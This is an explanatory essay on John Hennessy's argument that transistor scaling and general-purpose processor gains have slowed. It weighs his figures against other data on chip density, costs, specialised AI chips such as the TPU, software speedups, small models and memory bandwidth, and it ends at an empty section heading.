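# John Hennessy on the end of Moore's law and AI's demand for computing power and energy

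## Moore's law, Dennard scaling and how Hennessy says they ended

John Hennessy is an American computer scientist and the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since at least 2015 he has argued that chip technology no longer improves fast enough to make ordinary processors much faster, and that the computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) will have to come from specialised chips, better software and new kinds of AI model. His argument starts with Moore's law and Dennard scaling, two trends that held for decades in transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip.

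Hennessy joined Stanford University in 1977 and became a leader in the design of reduced instruction set computers (RISC), processors that run a small set of simple instructions quickly. He co-founded MIPS Computer Systems to sell them, and in 1989 he and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, published the textbook *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*. He was president of Stanford from 2000 to 2016. Stanford HAI's short profile *John Hennessy* also lists the 2017 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, which he shared with Patterson. Alphabet designs and sells chips of the kind he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in one of his conclusions, though anyone can check the transistor figures independently.

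A general-purpose processor, or CPU, is a chip that runs any program reasonably well. A specialised chip is a programmable chip designed for one class of problems, such as graphics or neural networks. Hennessy calls it a "domain-specific architecture". Training is the computation that uses data to set the numbers inside an AI model, called its parameters. Inference is the computation a trained model does each time it answers a request. Engineers count both in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

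### Why smaller transistors once needed no extra power

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, which is the version Hennessy and Patterson (2019) use as their yardstick in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. Hennessy describes Moore's law as a goal that the industry set itself, and nothing in physics requires it.

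Dennard scaling concerns heat. Every transistor gives off heat when it switches, and a chip can shed only so much heat from each square millimetre. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out with colleagues in 1974 how a manufacturer could go on adding transistors without adding heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the alternative bluntly: a chip with ever more transistors and no such rule would eventually melt. The rule follows from a formula for the power that a switching transistor uses:

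power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge a transistor must take on for each volt, and frequency is how often it switches each second.

If engineers shrink every length in a transistor to 0.7 of its old value, roughly one generation of manufacturing, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of an insulating layer, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7. Dennard's recipe lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well, which takes voltage squared to 0.49. The smaller transistor also switches about 1.43 times as often. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it falls to 0.49, the same factor as the area. Each square millimetre therefore gives off as much heat as before while holding about twice as many transistors,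 each working about 1.43 times as fast.

Everything here depends on the voltage. If it stays where it was, the sum comes out differently:

| After shrinking lengths to 0.7 | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | about 2 |

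With a fixed voltage, heat per square millimetre doubles in a single generation. Engineers can limit the increase by keeping the frequency fixed too. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 times its previous value, but heat per square millimetre still rises about 1.4-fold.

Voltage stopped falling because a transistor is an imperfect switch. It turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current still leaks through below that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slow, and each cut of 60 to 100 millivolts in the threshold raises the leakage about tenfold. Smaller transistors also leak more for other reasons, which raises energy use and causes errors, as Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes. Chips that ran at five volts could take large voltage cuts, but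 once supply voltages reached about one volt, further cuts would have added more energy use through leakage than they saved in switching.

Hennessy and Patterson write that Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012. Splitting Infinity puts the end at around 2006. This small difference probably depends on whether the end is dated from the first slowdown or the last gain. Moore's law lasted longer. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but processors had to slow their clocks and turn off idle sections to limit heat. Adding transistors therefore no longer increased speed proportionally, and the yearly improvement in CPUs fell to a few percent.

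### How far behind Moore's law the industry is

Hennessy and Patterson write that Moore's law began to slow around 2000. By 2018, they estimate, Moore's projection was roughly 15 times the actual density of Intel's microprocessors. They expected the gap to widen as the technology neared its physical limits. Moore had said in 2003 that a slowdown was inevitable.

Hennessy gave newer numbers in a 2025 podcast interview with Software Engineering Daily. He said that over "50 plus" years the industry has scaled by a factor of about 10 million and has fallen short of Moore's projection by a factor of about 25. Together, these figures imply a projected gain of about 250 million, which is about 28 doublings, or 56 years at two years each, consistent with his time span. The actual gain of 10 million is a little over 23 doublings, so chips are where Moore's timetable would have put them about nine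 years earlier, a modest shortfall compared with the total gain.

Hennessy also said in that interview that the gap had really opened in "the last few years", but his own figures do not support this. A 15-fold gap is a delay of nearly eight years and a 25-fold gap is a delay of a little over nine, so most of the lost time had built up by 2018. The figures imply roughly one doubling every three and a half years between 2000 and 2018, and one every two and a half years since. Both gaps are round figures, and Hennessy did not say in the podcast which chips he had in mind, so he may have compared different things on the two occasions. His estimates suggest that the industry has run behind schedule for about 25 years, but they are not good enough evidence that the slowdown is getting steeper.

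Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, gave a keynote talk in October 2026 on the first results from a database of processors that his firm built with colleagues at MIT. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots the transistor counts of CPUs from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". This is good support for Hennessy, since it comes from outside his circle and extends seven years beyond the 2019 article's comparison. However, Koomey fits one trend line to the whole half-century, which gives an average growth rate but doesn't show when the rate changed. The graph also covers only CPUs, while much of the money in chipmaking now goes into processors for AI.

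### Whether Moore's law has ended

Hennessy does not think transistors have stopped shrinking, though the heading "End of Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling" in his article with Patterson could suggest it. In *An Interview with Stanford University President John Hennessy*, from July 2015, Patterson said that people who hear Moore's law is ending think the technology will stop improving, when in fact it will only slow down. Hennessy agreed. He said the law was beginning "to wane", spoke of a "sunset period", and added, "There hasn't been doubling for quite some time now." Taken literally, that remark is wrong, because transistor counts have doubled several times since 2000, but he presumably meant doubling on Moore's timetable. Ten years later, on the podcast, he used the word "plateauing".

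Chipmakers have recently made a strong case that much more scaling is possible. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology that fits nearly 100 billion transistors into the area of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the chip it showed in 2021 (IBM, 2026). The technology stacks and staggers transistors in layers, and IBM expects this approach to allow at least another decade of scaling. A few days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* that imec, a Belgian research centre on which much of the industry relies, had planned new generations of chips for the next twelve years.

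The names of these generations are weak evidence of progress. IBM calls its technology "0.7 nanometre" but concedes that such labels now refer to a generation of manufacturing, not a physical size. Splitting Infinity puts the true size of the transistors in today's "2 nanometre" chips closer to 45 nanometres. Density is a better measure, and by it IBM's announcement fits Hennessy's account rather well. One doubling in five years is progress, but Moore's timetable would have brought more than a fivefold gain. The chip is also a laboratory result, which IBM thinks could reach production in five years at the earliest. IBM projects up to 50 percent more performance *or* 70 percent greater energy efficiency, whereas a generation under Dennard's rule brought faster switching and lower power together.

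Planned improvements in chip manufacturing look even slower. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028. A14 will pack logic a little over 20 percent more densely than the N2 process, which TSMC scheduled for volume production in late 2025. A13 will follow a year after A14 and save a further 6 percent of area, according to TSMC (2026). Together, these steps would increase density by about 28 percent in four years, whereas Moore's law calls for a fourfold increase. At that rate, density would take about eleven years to double.

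Hennessy expects the shortfall to grow most in memory. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits, have shrunk less from one generation to the next than the logic around them. This affects AI chips more than most because they need a lot of SRAM. On-chip memory took up about a third of the area of the first TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. IBM announced what it calls 40 percent scaling in SRAM, which would help somewhat. If that means cells 40 percent smaller, about 1.7 times as many would fit in the same area, so SRAM density would still grow slightly less than that of the chip as a whole.

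TSMC does offer its AI customers larger packages. A chipmaking machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and TSMC now joins silicon equal to 5.5 of those areas in a single package. It plans 14-area packages for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory, and 40-area packages for 2029. Going from 5.5 to 14 areas is a 2.5-fold increase in about two years, which is faster than Moore's law if a package counts as one chip.

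Some observers think packaging also explains part of the slowdown. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the industry's own roadmap, according to which manufacturers may be shrinking transistors more slowly because packaging and cleverer circuit layouts have made shrinking less urgent. On that view, the delay is partly a choice, and physical limits account for less of it than Hennessy suggests. This is probably partly right. But companies tend to look for alternatives when the usual method gets expensive, and packaging adds transistors by adding silicon, which the customer has to pay for. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) points out that joining chips in this way raises the cost per transistor, because the manufacturer must make the connecting base as well as the chips.

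The case that Moore's law has actually ended is strongest on cost. Mark Horowitz, who chairs Stanford's electrical engineering department, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 podcast *Chips and the Future of Computing* that Moore's 1965 observation was about economics, specifically how many transistors it was cheapest to put on one chip. That number kept doubling while the price of a given area of silicon rose only slowly, so each transistor became cheaper. Horowitz says that density still rises but that the cost per transistor has stopped falling and may even have gone up a little, though he adds that he does not run a factory and does not know the exact figures. The Stanford review dates the change to about 2012. Its chart comes from a 2019 Qualcomm presentation and stops around 2016, so it is better evidence of when costs stopped falling than of current costs. In *Moore's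 Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025), an industry analyst who has championed the law for more than forty years, also concludes that it is dead, because the cost of a given area of silicon is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

Hennessy anticipated the problem of cost in 2015, when he asked Patterson, "How are we going to continue to make it cheaper?" For AI, the price of a transistor may matter more than the number that fit on a chip, because a developer who needs ten times as much computing can buy ten times as many chips. While transistors kept getting cheaper, the developer could avoid much of the cost by waiting a few years. If their price stays flat, ten times the silicon costs about ten times as much.

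## Why general-purpose processors stopped getting much faster

While transistors were improving on schedule, engineers also kept finding better ways to use them. In the opening chapter of the textbook *Computer Architecture* (seventh edition), Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025) estimate that improvements in transistors and circuits alone would have made processors about 35 percent faster each year. Processors actually improved by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. Over those 17 years, the difference compounds to a factor of 7.5, which is roughly what better design contributed.

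Hennessy argues that design could not make up for any of the loss when Dennard scaling ended. Designers' two main ways to gain speed were speculation and multiple cores. Both waste energy, which had become the scarcest resource on the chip.

### Growth rates since the 1970s

Hennessy and Patterson divide processor history into five eras. They measure speed with the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of ordinary programs such as compilers and chess engines.

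| Period | Growth a year | Time to double | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | Transistors improved |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | under 2 years | RISC; cores ran several instructions at once |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | about 3.5 years | Dennard scaling faded; chips gained more cores |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | about 6 years | Extra cores brought less and less |
| From 2015 | about 3% | about 20 years | "End of the Line" |

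Hennessy gave a slightly higher current figure in his 2025 interview with Software Engineering Daily. He said companies once had little reason to rewrite slow software because it would run 50 percent faster a year later anyway. Now it runs "5% faster if you're lucky".

Both figures are too low, and the best evidence comes from Hennessy's own textbook. *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, a set of lecture slides from Florida State University, reproduces a graph from the textbook's previous edition. The caption gives growth since 2015 as 3.5 percent a year but notes that there were "too few results" from the 2017 version of the benchmarks to plot. The estimate therefore rested on only a few years of data from an older version. With several more years of data, Hennessy and colleagues now put growth since 2015 at 9 percent a year, or a doubling every eight years.

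Other measurements agree with the new figure. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) finds growth of 10.5 percent a year on the 2017 benchmarks. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for astrophysical simulations, uses a different test, PassMark. Its fitted curve for single-core performance implies growth of about 9 percent a year since 2008.

The SPEC results are a flawed measure of single-core speed because, since 2007, the fastest ones have come from compilers that automatically spread a program over several cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) removes this effect and still finds growth of 21 percent a year after 2004, close to the 23 percent in the table. PassMark's single-core test also avoids the problem, so the 9 percent is probably not due only to extra cores. Results from the next few years will be harder to compare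 with earlier ones because SPEC replaced its benchmarks in May 2026 with a suite of 52 programs, up from 43. SPEC (2026) lists a Python interpreter and a neural translation program among the additions.

The correction is large, but most of Hennessy's argument still holds. At 3.5 percent a year, a processor becomes 1.4 times as fast in a decade. At 9 percent it becomes 2.4 times as fast, and at 52 percent it would become 66 times as fast. But the newer data contradict Hennessy's January 2026 slides, hosted by Stanford University, which describe CPUs as having "flatlined" after about 2012. He was more cautious in the abstract of an earlier MIT CSAIL talk, *The End of Road for General Purpose Processors*, writing that progress "may hit an asymptote", but that has not happened yet either.

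### Speculation and wasted work

A processor fetches each instruction, decodes it, does the arithmetic and stores the result. A pipeline overlaps these steps, as an assembly line does, so new instructions start before earlier ones finish. Hennessy and Patterson describe a modern core, which is one complete processor on a chip that may hold many, with a 15-stage pipeline. It can start four instructions in each clock cycle, so up to 60 can be in progress at once.

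About a quarter of the instructions that programs execute are branches, where the next instruction depends on a result, such as whether an account balance is below zero. About 15 of the 60 instructions in progress are therefore branches whose outcomes the core has not yet computed. If the core waited for each one, most of the pipeline would be empty, so it guesses the outcome and continues, which engineers call speculation. After a wrong guess, it has to discard the work that followed the branch and go back.

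Suppose each guess is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All 15 are then right with probability *p*¹⁵. To waste work only 10 percent of the time, the core needs

*p*¹⁵ = 0.9, so *p* = 0.9^(1/15) ≈ 0.993

Each guess must be right 99.3 percent of the time. This calculation uses the chance that all the guesses are right rather than the share of work that survives, but counting instructions gives almost the same answer. At 99.3 percent, the core guesses wrong about once in 143 branches, or roughly 570 instructions. If each wrong guess discards a full pipeline of 60 instructions, the core throws away 60 out of every 630, or 9.5 percent.

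Few ordinary programs have branches this predictable. Hennessy and Patterson report measurements made on an Intel Core i7. Hennessy (2019) credits the measurements to Lu Peng and Ying Zhang of Louisiana State University in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*. On average, 19 percent of the instructions were wasted. The share ranged from 1 percent for a program that simulates a quantum computer to 39 percent for one that schedules vehicles. A Go program wasted 32 percent and a chess program 25 percent. These figures understate the energy loss, because the core also uses energy to restore the state it was in before the wrong guess.

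Designers could not simply push the method further because, by the same formula, having more instructions in progress wastes a larger share of the work unless prediction also improves. In the 15-branch example, 19 percent of the work is wasted even though 98.6 percent of the guesses are right. If designers doubled the number of instructions in progress to 120 and kept the same accuracy, the core would have about 30 branches to guess and would waste roughly a third of its work.

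By 2023 Hennessy was saying that "speculation is kind of played out". *Next-Level Computing Will Overcome Energy Limits*, by the investment firm TDK Ventures, describes an event where he said that a recent Intel processor has 100 to 150 instructions in progress and has guessed the outcomes of three to six branches. That branch count doesn't fit his earlier account. If a quarter of the instructions are branches, 150 instructions contain about 37, and each guess would have to be right 99.7 percent of the time to keep waste to 10 percent. He was speaking off the cuff, and the higher branch count would only strengthen his case.

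He probably goes too far, however, in calling the method exhausted. The Core i7 data come from a 2006 set of benchmarks, and prediction may well have improved since. *KHARMA* attributes most of the single-core progress since 2008 to "hard-won" increases in the number of instructions a core completes per clock cycle. These gains come from design and continue, but at a fraction of the old rate. Hennessy expects even less further gain from caches, the small, fast memories that keep recent data close to the core. Chips now have up to four levels of cache, and he sees little sense in adding more.

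### Multiple cores and Amdahl's law

In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors and joined other companies in putting several cores on each chip. The survey *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) cites projections from that period that single cores, if developed along the same path, would soon produce more heat than ordinary passive cooling could remove. Hennessy described the change to Software Engineering Daily as a retreat. He said designers had used up their good ideas over 15 or 20 years and "we were at a dead end".

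Several slower cores can do more work for the same energy than one very fast core, provided that all of them have something to do. Amdahl's law, which is more than 50 years old, gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of a program's running time on one core is serial, meaning that only one core can work on it, and the rest divides perfectly among *N* cores, then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

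For a program that is 1 percent serial, the speedup on 64 cores is 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/64), or about 39. Because the parallel part now runs so much faster, the serial part takes up 39 percent of the running time, during which 63 cores are idle. If the program is 10 percent serial, the speedup on 64 cores is less than 9, and it cannot exceed 10 with any number of cores.

For the 1 percent case, Hennessy and Patterson put the speedup at about 35, while the formula gives 39. They conclude that the chip wastes about 45 percent of its energy, since it draws power for 64 cores and does the work of 35. With a speedup of 39, the waste would be about 39 percent. They don't show their working, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. It matters more that both percentages assume idle cores use as much power as busy ones. Real chips can turn idle cores off, as Hennessy and Patterson point out, so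 both percentages are closer to a worst case than to a typical loss.

Amdahl's law also limits programs much less when their work divides well among cores. According to *KHARMA*, the combined performance of a CPU's cores grew by about 32 percent a year between 2006 and 2023, against 9 percent for a single core. Graphics processors, or GPUs, the specialised chips that now do much of the world's AI computing, grew by about 40 percent a year in the same period. For programs that can keep every core busy, CPUs have thus improved nearly as fast as GPUs, which hardly fits Hennessy's description of them.

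That user has had to pay for most of the improvement, though. *Cloudspecs*, a study by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis presented in January 2026, compared the machines that Amazon's cloud service has rented out since 2015. The largest number of cores in a machine designed for heavy computation rose from 18 to 192. Performance per dollar on the SPEC integer benchmarks only tripled in ten years, and without Amazon's own Graviton processors it would have roughly doubled. At the historical rate of one doubling every two years, it would have risen 32-fold.

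Amazon's profit margins don't seem to be the reason. Steinert and colleagues also estimated performance per dollar for AMD's server processors from their list prices and specifications, and found a gain of only 1.7 times between 2017 and 2025. This strongly supports Hennessy. We would expect so small a gain if transistors have stopped getting cheaper, since extra cores need extra transistors.

### Heat and dark silicon

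Without Dennard scaling, a chip's heat output rises almost in proportion to its number of cores. Users will accept only so much cooling equipment, especially, as Hennessy and Patterson point out, on a phone. A chip may therefore have more transistors than it can safely run at full speed at the same time. Engineers call the part that must stay idle "dark silicon".

The effect shows up in product specifications. The Xeon E-2378G, an eight-core Intel chip in the textbook's latest performance graph, has a basic clock speed of 2.8 gigahertz but can reach 5.1 gigahertz for short periods or when few of its cores are busy. It cannot run all eight cores at the top speed for long. The chip shifts its power allowance from idle cores to active ones, which makes dark silicon less of a loss than the name suggests.

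Hennessy thinks this means extra transistors can no longer easily be put to use. In his 2019 slides, he argues that energy use grows with the number of active cores, so performance would have to grow just as fast to justify the extra energy, which Amdahl's law makes "highly unlikely". He also says that processors have reached their power limit and that heat removal is "maxed out".

That last claim has turned out to be wrong for servers. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (2024), an analysis of energy tests on computers with Intel and AMD processors, finds that power consumption has risen continuously and that the data show no physical limit yet. Data centre operators have evidently been willing to supply more power and better cooling, a possibility Hennessy and Patterson allowed for. The study also finds that energy efficiency has improved continuously and substantially, so performance has grown faster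 than power consumption. Phones and laptops have much less room to increase power, since their users have to carry the battery and touch the case.

### What this means for programmers

Many years ago Hennessy asked Maurice Wilkes, a British computing pioneer, what would happen when hardware stopped getting one and a half times faster every year. Wilkes replied that programmers would have to "get a lot smarter and a lot more careful". Hennessy thinks this has come true. Earlier processors found instructions to run in parallel without help from the programmer. With multiple cores, the programmer has to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time. Many chips, including Apple's, now also combine fast cores, low-power cores and AI processors, so someone has to decide which part of the work should run on which processor.

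Computing for AI need not slow down at the same rate. Speculation fails when a program's next step is hard to predict, and extra cores don't help during long serial stretches. Neural networks consist mostly of linear algebra, which Hennessy calls "comparatively well-structured" next to ordinary code. When a chip multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, it computes a million results, none of which depends on another. The order of the operations is known in advance, so the chip needs almost no speculation. If 0.01 percent of such a job is serial, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 63.6 on 64 cores. Heat still limits how much arithmetic a chip can do, but a designer who builds only for this kind of work can leave out most of the hardware for speculation and use the power for arithmetic.

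## Specialised chips, better software and smaller models

Hennessy's case for specialised chips starts from how little of a CPU's energy goes into arithmetic. In his 2019 slides, Hennessy lists the energy of common operations in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, using figures from Mark Horowitz:

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 |
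| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Access to registers (the core's working storage) | 6 |
| Access to the first-level cache | 10 |
| Access to the third-level cache | 100 |
| Control, per instruction | 20–40 |
| Access to memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

To multiply two 32-bit numbers, a CPU has to fetch the instruction from a cache, decide when to run it and read the numbers from its registers. The whole operation uses about 50 picojoules, including 30 for control. The multiplication itself uses less than 8 percent of the total, and for a 32-bit addition the share is 0.2 percent. Fetching a number from outside the chip uses as much energy as 350 to 700 multiplications.

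These figures are old and rough. The slides date them to 2016, and the Horowitz paper cited by Hennessy and Patterson is from 2014. They also put the energy of a cache access at about 200 times that of a 32-bit addition, while the table gives 100. AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. According to Hennessy's January 2026 slides, an HBM access uses a quarter of the energy of an ordinary memory access. That would still equal the energy of about 90 to 175 multiplications, so moving data still uses far more energy than computing with it.

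### How specialised chips save energy

Hennessy and Patterson give four reasons why a specialised chip can do better, and they consider simpler parallelism the most important. Each core in a multicore CPU fetches and schedules its own instructions, whereas a specialised chip can use one instruction to drive many arithmetic units in lockstep. By the table's figures, fetching and controlling an instruction takes about 40 picojoules, or about 2.5 picojoules per multiplication if 16 units share it.

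The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, can also schedule in advance which operations will run together, so the chip needs no hardware for speculation. Intel and Hewlett Packard tried this in Itanium, a general-purpose processor, but it struggled because a compiler cannot predict the branches and memory accesses of ordinary programs. Those of a neural network are mostly predictable. Control circuits take up 2 percent of the first TPU, compared with 30 percent of a core in Intel's Skylake CPUs.

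Specialised chips also let software manage their memory. A CPU's caches often use about half of the processor's energy, and they work badly when a program reads a large amount of data only once. Because a neural network reads its data in a regular order, the compiler can plan each transfer ahead of time.

Calculating with less precise numbers also saves energy. CPUs usually work with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but 16 bits are often enough for training and 4 to 16 for inference. Going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy of a multiplication by 70 percent. A whole processor saves less, because arithmetic is only part of its energy use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 language models that anyone can download. Versions with 8-bit parameters used about a quarter less energy than 16-bit ones, with no measurable loss in test scores.

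The remaining reason is the programming language. A compiler cannot easily tell from ordinary Python or C code that a program is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). In a specialised language such as TensorFlow, the programmer specifies the operation directly, so the compiler can fit it to the chip.

Hennessy warned in 2019 that most earlier attempts to outperform CPUs with specialised designs had failed, but he thought this time was different. The main reason is probably that CPUs now improve more slowly. When they improved by 52 percent a year, they became 3.5 times as fast during a three-year design project, which could erase a specialised chip's advantage. At 9 percent a year, they become only 1.3 times as fast.

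### The first TPU

Google put its first TPU to work in 2015, for inference only. At its centre is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak speed is

65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million cycles ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The grid is a "systolic array", a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson published in the late 1970s. Each unit passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip can read a number once and use it in up to 256 multiplications. This avoids many of the memory accesses that use so much energy.

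On six kinds of inference common in Google's data centres, the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as a CPU. It also did over 80 times as much work for the same energy, compared with Google's goal of a tenfold improvement. Hennessy cautions that the TPU used 8-bit integers, while the GPU it was compared with used floating-point numbers. Part of the TPU's lead over the GPU therefore came from lower precision, which GPU designers could copy. Nvidia's recent GPUs can use 4-bit numbers.

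The test also favoured the TPU because Google had designed the chip for this kind of work. But an 80-fold gain is so large that the TPU would still have an advantage over CPUs even if much of the gain came from bias in the test.

### Faster software

Hennessy also thinks programmers waste much of the speed their chips already offer. He and Patterson use an example from Leiserson and colleagues, who multiplied two matrices with a plain Python program on an Intel processor and then improved the program in four steps. Hennessy says the processor had 18 cores.

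| Step | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the program in C | 47 | 47 |
| Divide the work among the cores | 7.8 | 366 |
| Arrange the data to suit the caches | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Use instructions that do 16 operations at once | 9.3 | 62,806 |

Python is slow here because it interprets each line again every time it runs, while a compiler translates C once in advance.

This is an extreme case, since matrix multiplication is unusually easy to divide among cores and to arrange in memory. Hennessy and Patterson admit that a programmer would normally use a ready-made library for it, and they expect gains of 100 to 1,000 times for many other programs. The example is also poor evidence of how much AI could still gain, because although AI developers often write in Python, the heavy arithmetic already runs in libraries that use all four steps.

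AI companies report large gains from other improvements in software. At Nvidia's conference in March 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that new software had raised the output of unchanged machines from about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to nearly 5,000 (NVIDIA, 2026). Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, says Google has to double its capacity to produce tokens about every six months. In an interview that 张 summarises in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, he attributes most of the increase to better software and models. Both men were promoting their own companies' work, but their accounts fit Hennessy's view that new hardware is only part of the answer.

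### Smaller models

At the 2023 event that TDK Ventures describes, Hennessy argued that a small model trained on carefully chosen data could beat a large one trained on poor data. He later told Software Engineering Daily that a model with a billion parameters can do "pretty well" at many tasks compared with one of 500 billion. He expects phones to run small models that pass difficult requests to a large model in the cloud. But he said that the successful small models draw on a large one, so someone still has to train the large model.

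According to one of his January 2026 slides, a model with 14 billion parameters reached 98 percent of the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model while using 20 percent of the energy. The slide does not name the models or the study. The most likely source is *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, since Hennessy is a co-author and the team tested Qwen3 models of both sizes, but this is a guess. The energy figure is surprisingly low, because the smaller model has 44 percent as many parameters and size alone would suggest a similar share of the energy. Shorter answers or a better fit with the hardware might explain the difference.

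Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that small models could handle 88.7 percent of more than a million questions if each question went to the small model best suited to it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model handled only 60 percent by itself. The team also found that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. This supports Hennessy's interest in better models, but it also suggests that hardware was still improving quickly. Running a small model on a laptop doesn't necessarily save energy, because laptop-class chips achieved less accuracy per watt than data-centre chips running the same model.

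Small models also lose more quality on hard tasks. *Small is Sufficient* (Da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared the best model for each of a range of tasks with a more efficient one. Switching to the efficient model saved 65.8 percent of the energy on average, with a 3.9 percent loss in quality. In mathematical reasoning, it saved only 36 percent, and the score fell from 22.3 to 18.2, a drop of about 18 percent.

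The number of parameters is a weak guide to energy use. Yang and Armour compared a 30-billion-parameter Granite model, set to reason at length before answering, with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that answered directly. The Granite model used 27 times as much energy and scored slightly lower. Across the models they tested with and without reasoning, turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7. On his slide, Hennessy advises people to choose the "right" model, which is good advice, but measured energy is a better basis for that choice than size.

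### Memory bandwidth and the end of the easy gains

In January 2026 Hennessy told a Stanford workshop on computer memory that the first decade of specialised chips was near its end and that the easy gains were "largely harvested". His four reasons for specialising help explain this, since most of the savings they describe can be made only once. A designer gains little by shrinking control circuits that take up only 2 percent of a chip, and there is little room to shorten numbers that have already been cut from 32 bits to 4.

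The gains that remain are uneven. Hennessy's figures for Google's TPUs show arithmetic growing much faster than memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second:

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v7 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 46 | 2,300 | 50-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 7,370 | 12-fold |
| Operations possible per byte moved | 77 | 312 | 4-fold |

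A v7 chip has to do 312 operations for each byte it reads or writes, or some of its arithmetic units will sit idle. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 billion operations and moves at least 6 million bytes. That is 333 operations per byte, just enough to keep the chip busy.

By contrast, when a chip writes text for a single user, it reads every parameter the model uses for each new token, at two bytes per parameter, and does one multiplication and one addition with each. This is one operation per byte, so the chip would use only about 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the chip also has to store and read separate data for each conversation, and this data grows as the text gets longer.

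Nvidia's chips show the same imbalance. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of its GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Bandwidth is still growing. Their figures for HBM imply a rise from about 4.1 terabytes a second for the H100 generation of 2022 to 16.4 for the Rubin generation of 2026, a fourfold gain in four years that matches the pace of Moore's law. Cost may be the bigger problem, because HBM became 35 percent more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025.

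Huang acknowledged the limit too. He said Nvidia's main system "runs out of steam" when a service has to produce 1,000 tokens a second, because the system lacks bandwidth. Nvidia now pairs it with chips based on technology from Groq, which keep their data in fast on-chip memory. Each Groq-based chip holds only 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for a Rubin processor, so a large model needs a great many of them.

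Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff predicted that specialisation would eventually hit an "accelerator wall". According to the survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), they argued that a specialised chip gains much of its advantage by making better use of a given number of transistors. Once the number of transistors a chip can power stops growing, designers have fewer ways to improve it and the returns shrink.

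The TPU figures don't show such a wall for arithmetic yet. Arithmetic speed rose 50-fold in the roughly eight years between v2 and v7, compared with the gain of about 16-fold that Moore's law would have brought. Some of that gain came from joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than Moore's law, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff's warning looks most relevant to memory.

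Designers can still specialise hardware further. In 2026 Google split its TPU into two chips for the first time, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *DAM* (Levis and Trippel, 2026), the introduction to the workshop where Hennessy spoke, proposes specialising memory as well. A model's parameters rarely change, so they could sit in dense memory that is slow to write but takes little energy to read. Intermediate results, which the chip writes and soon reads again, could go into memory that keeps data only briefly. Levis and Trippel's project is in its second year of seven, so it will be some time before anyone knows how much this helps.

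### Designing models and chips together

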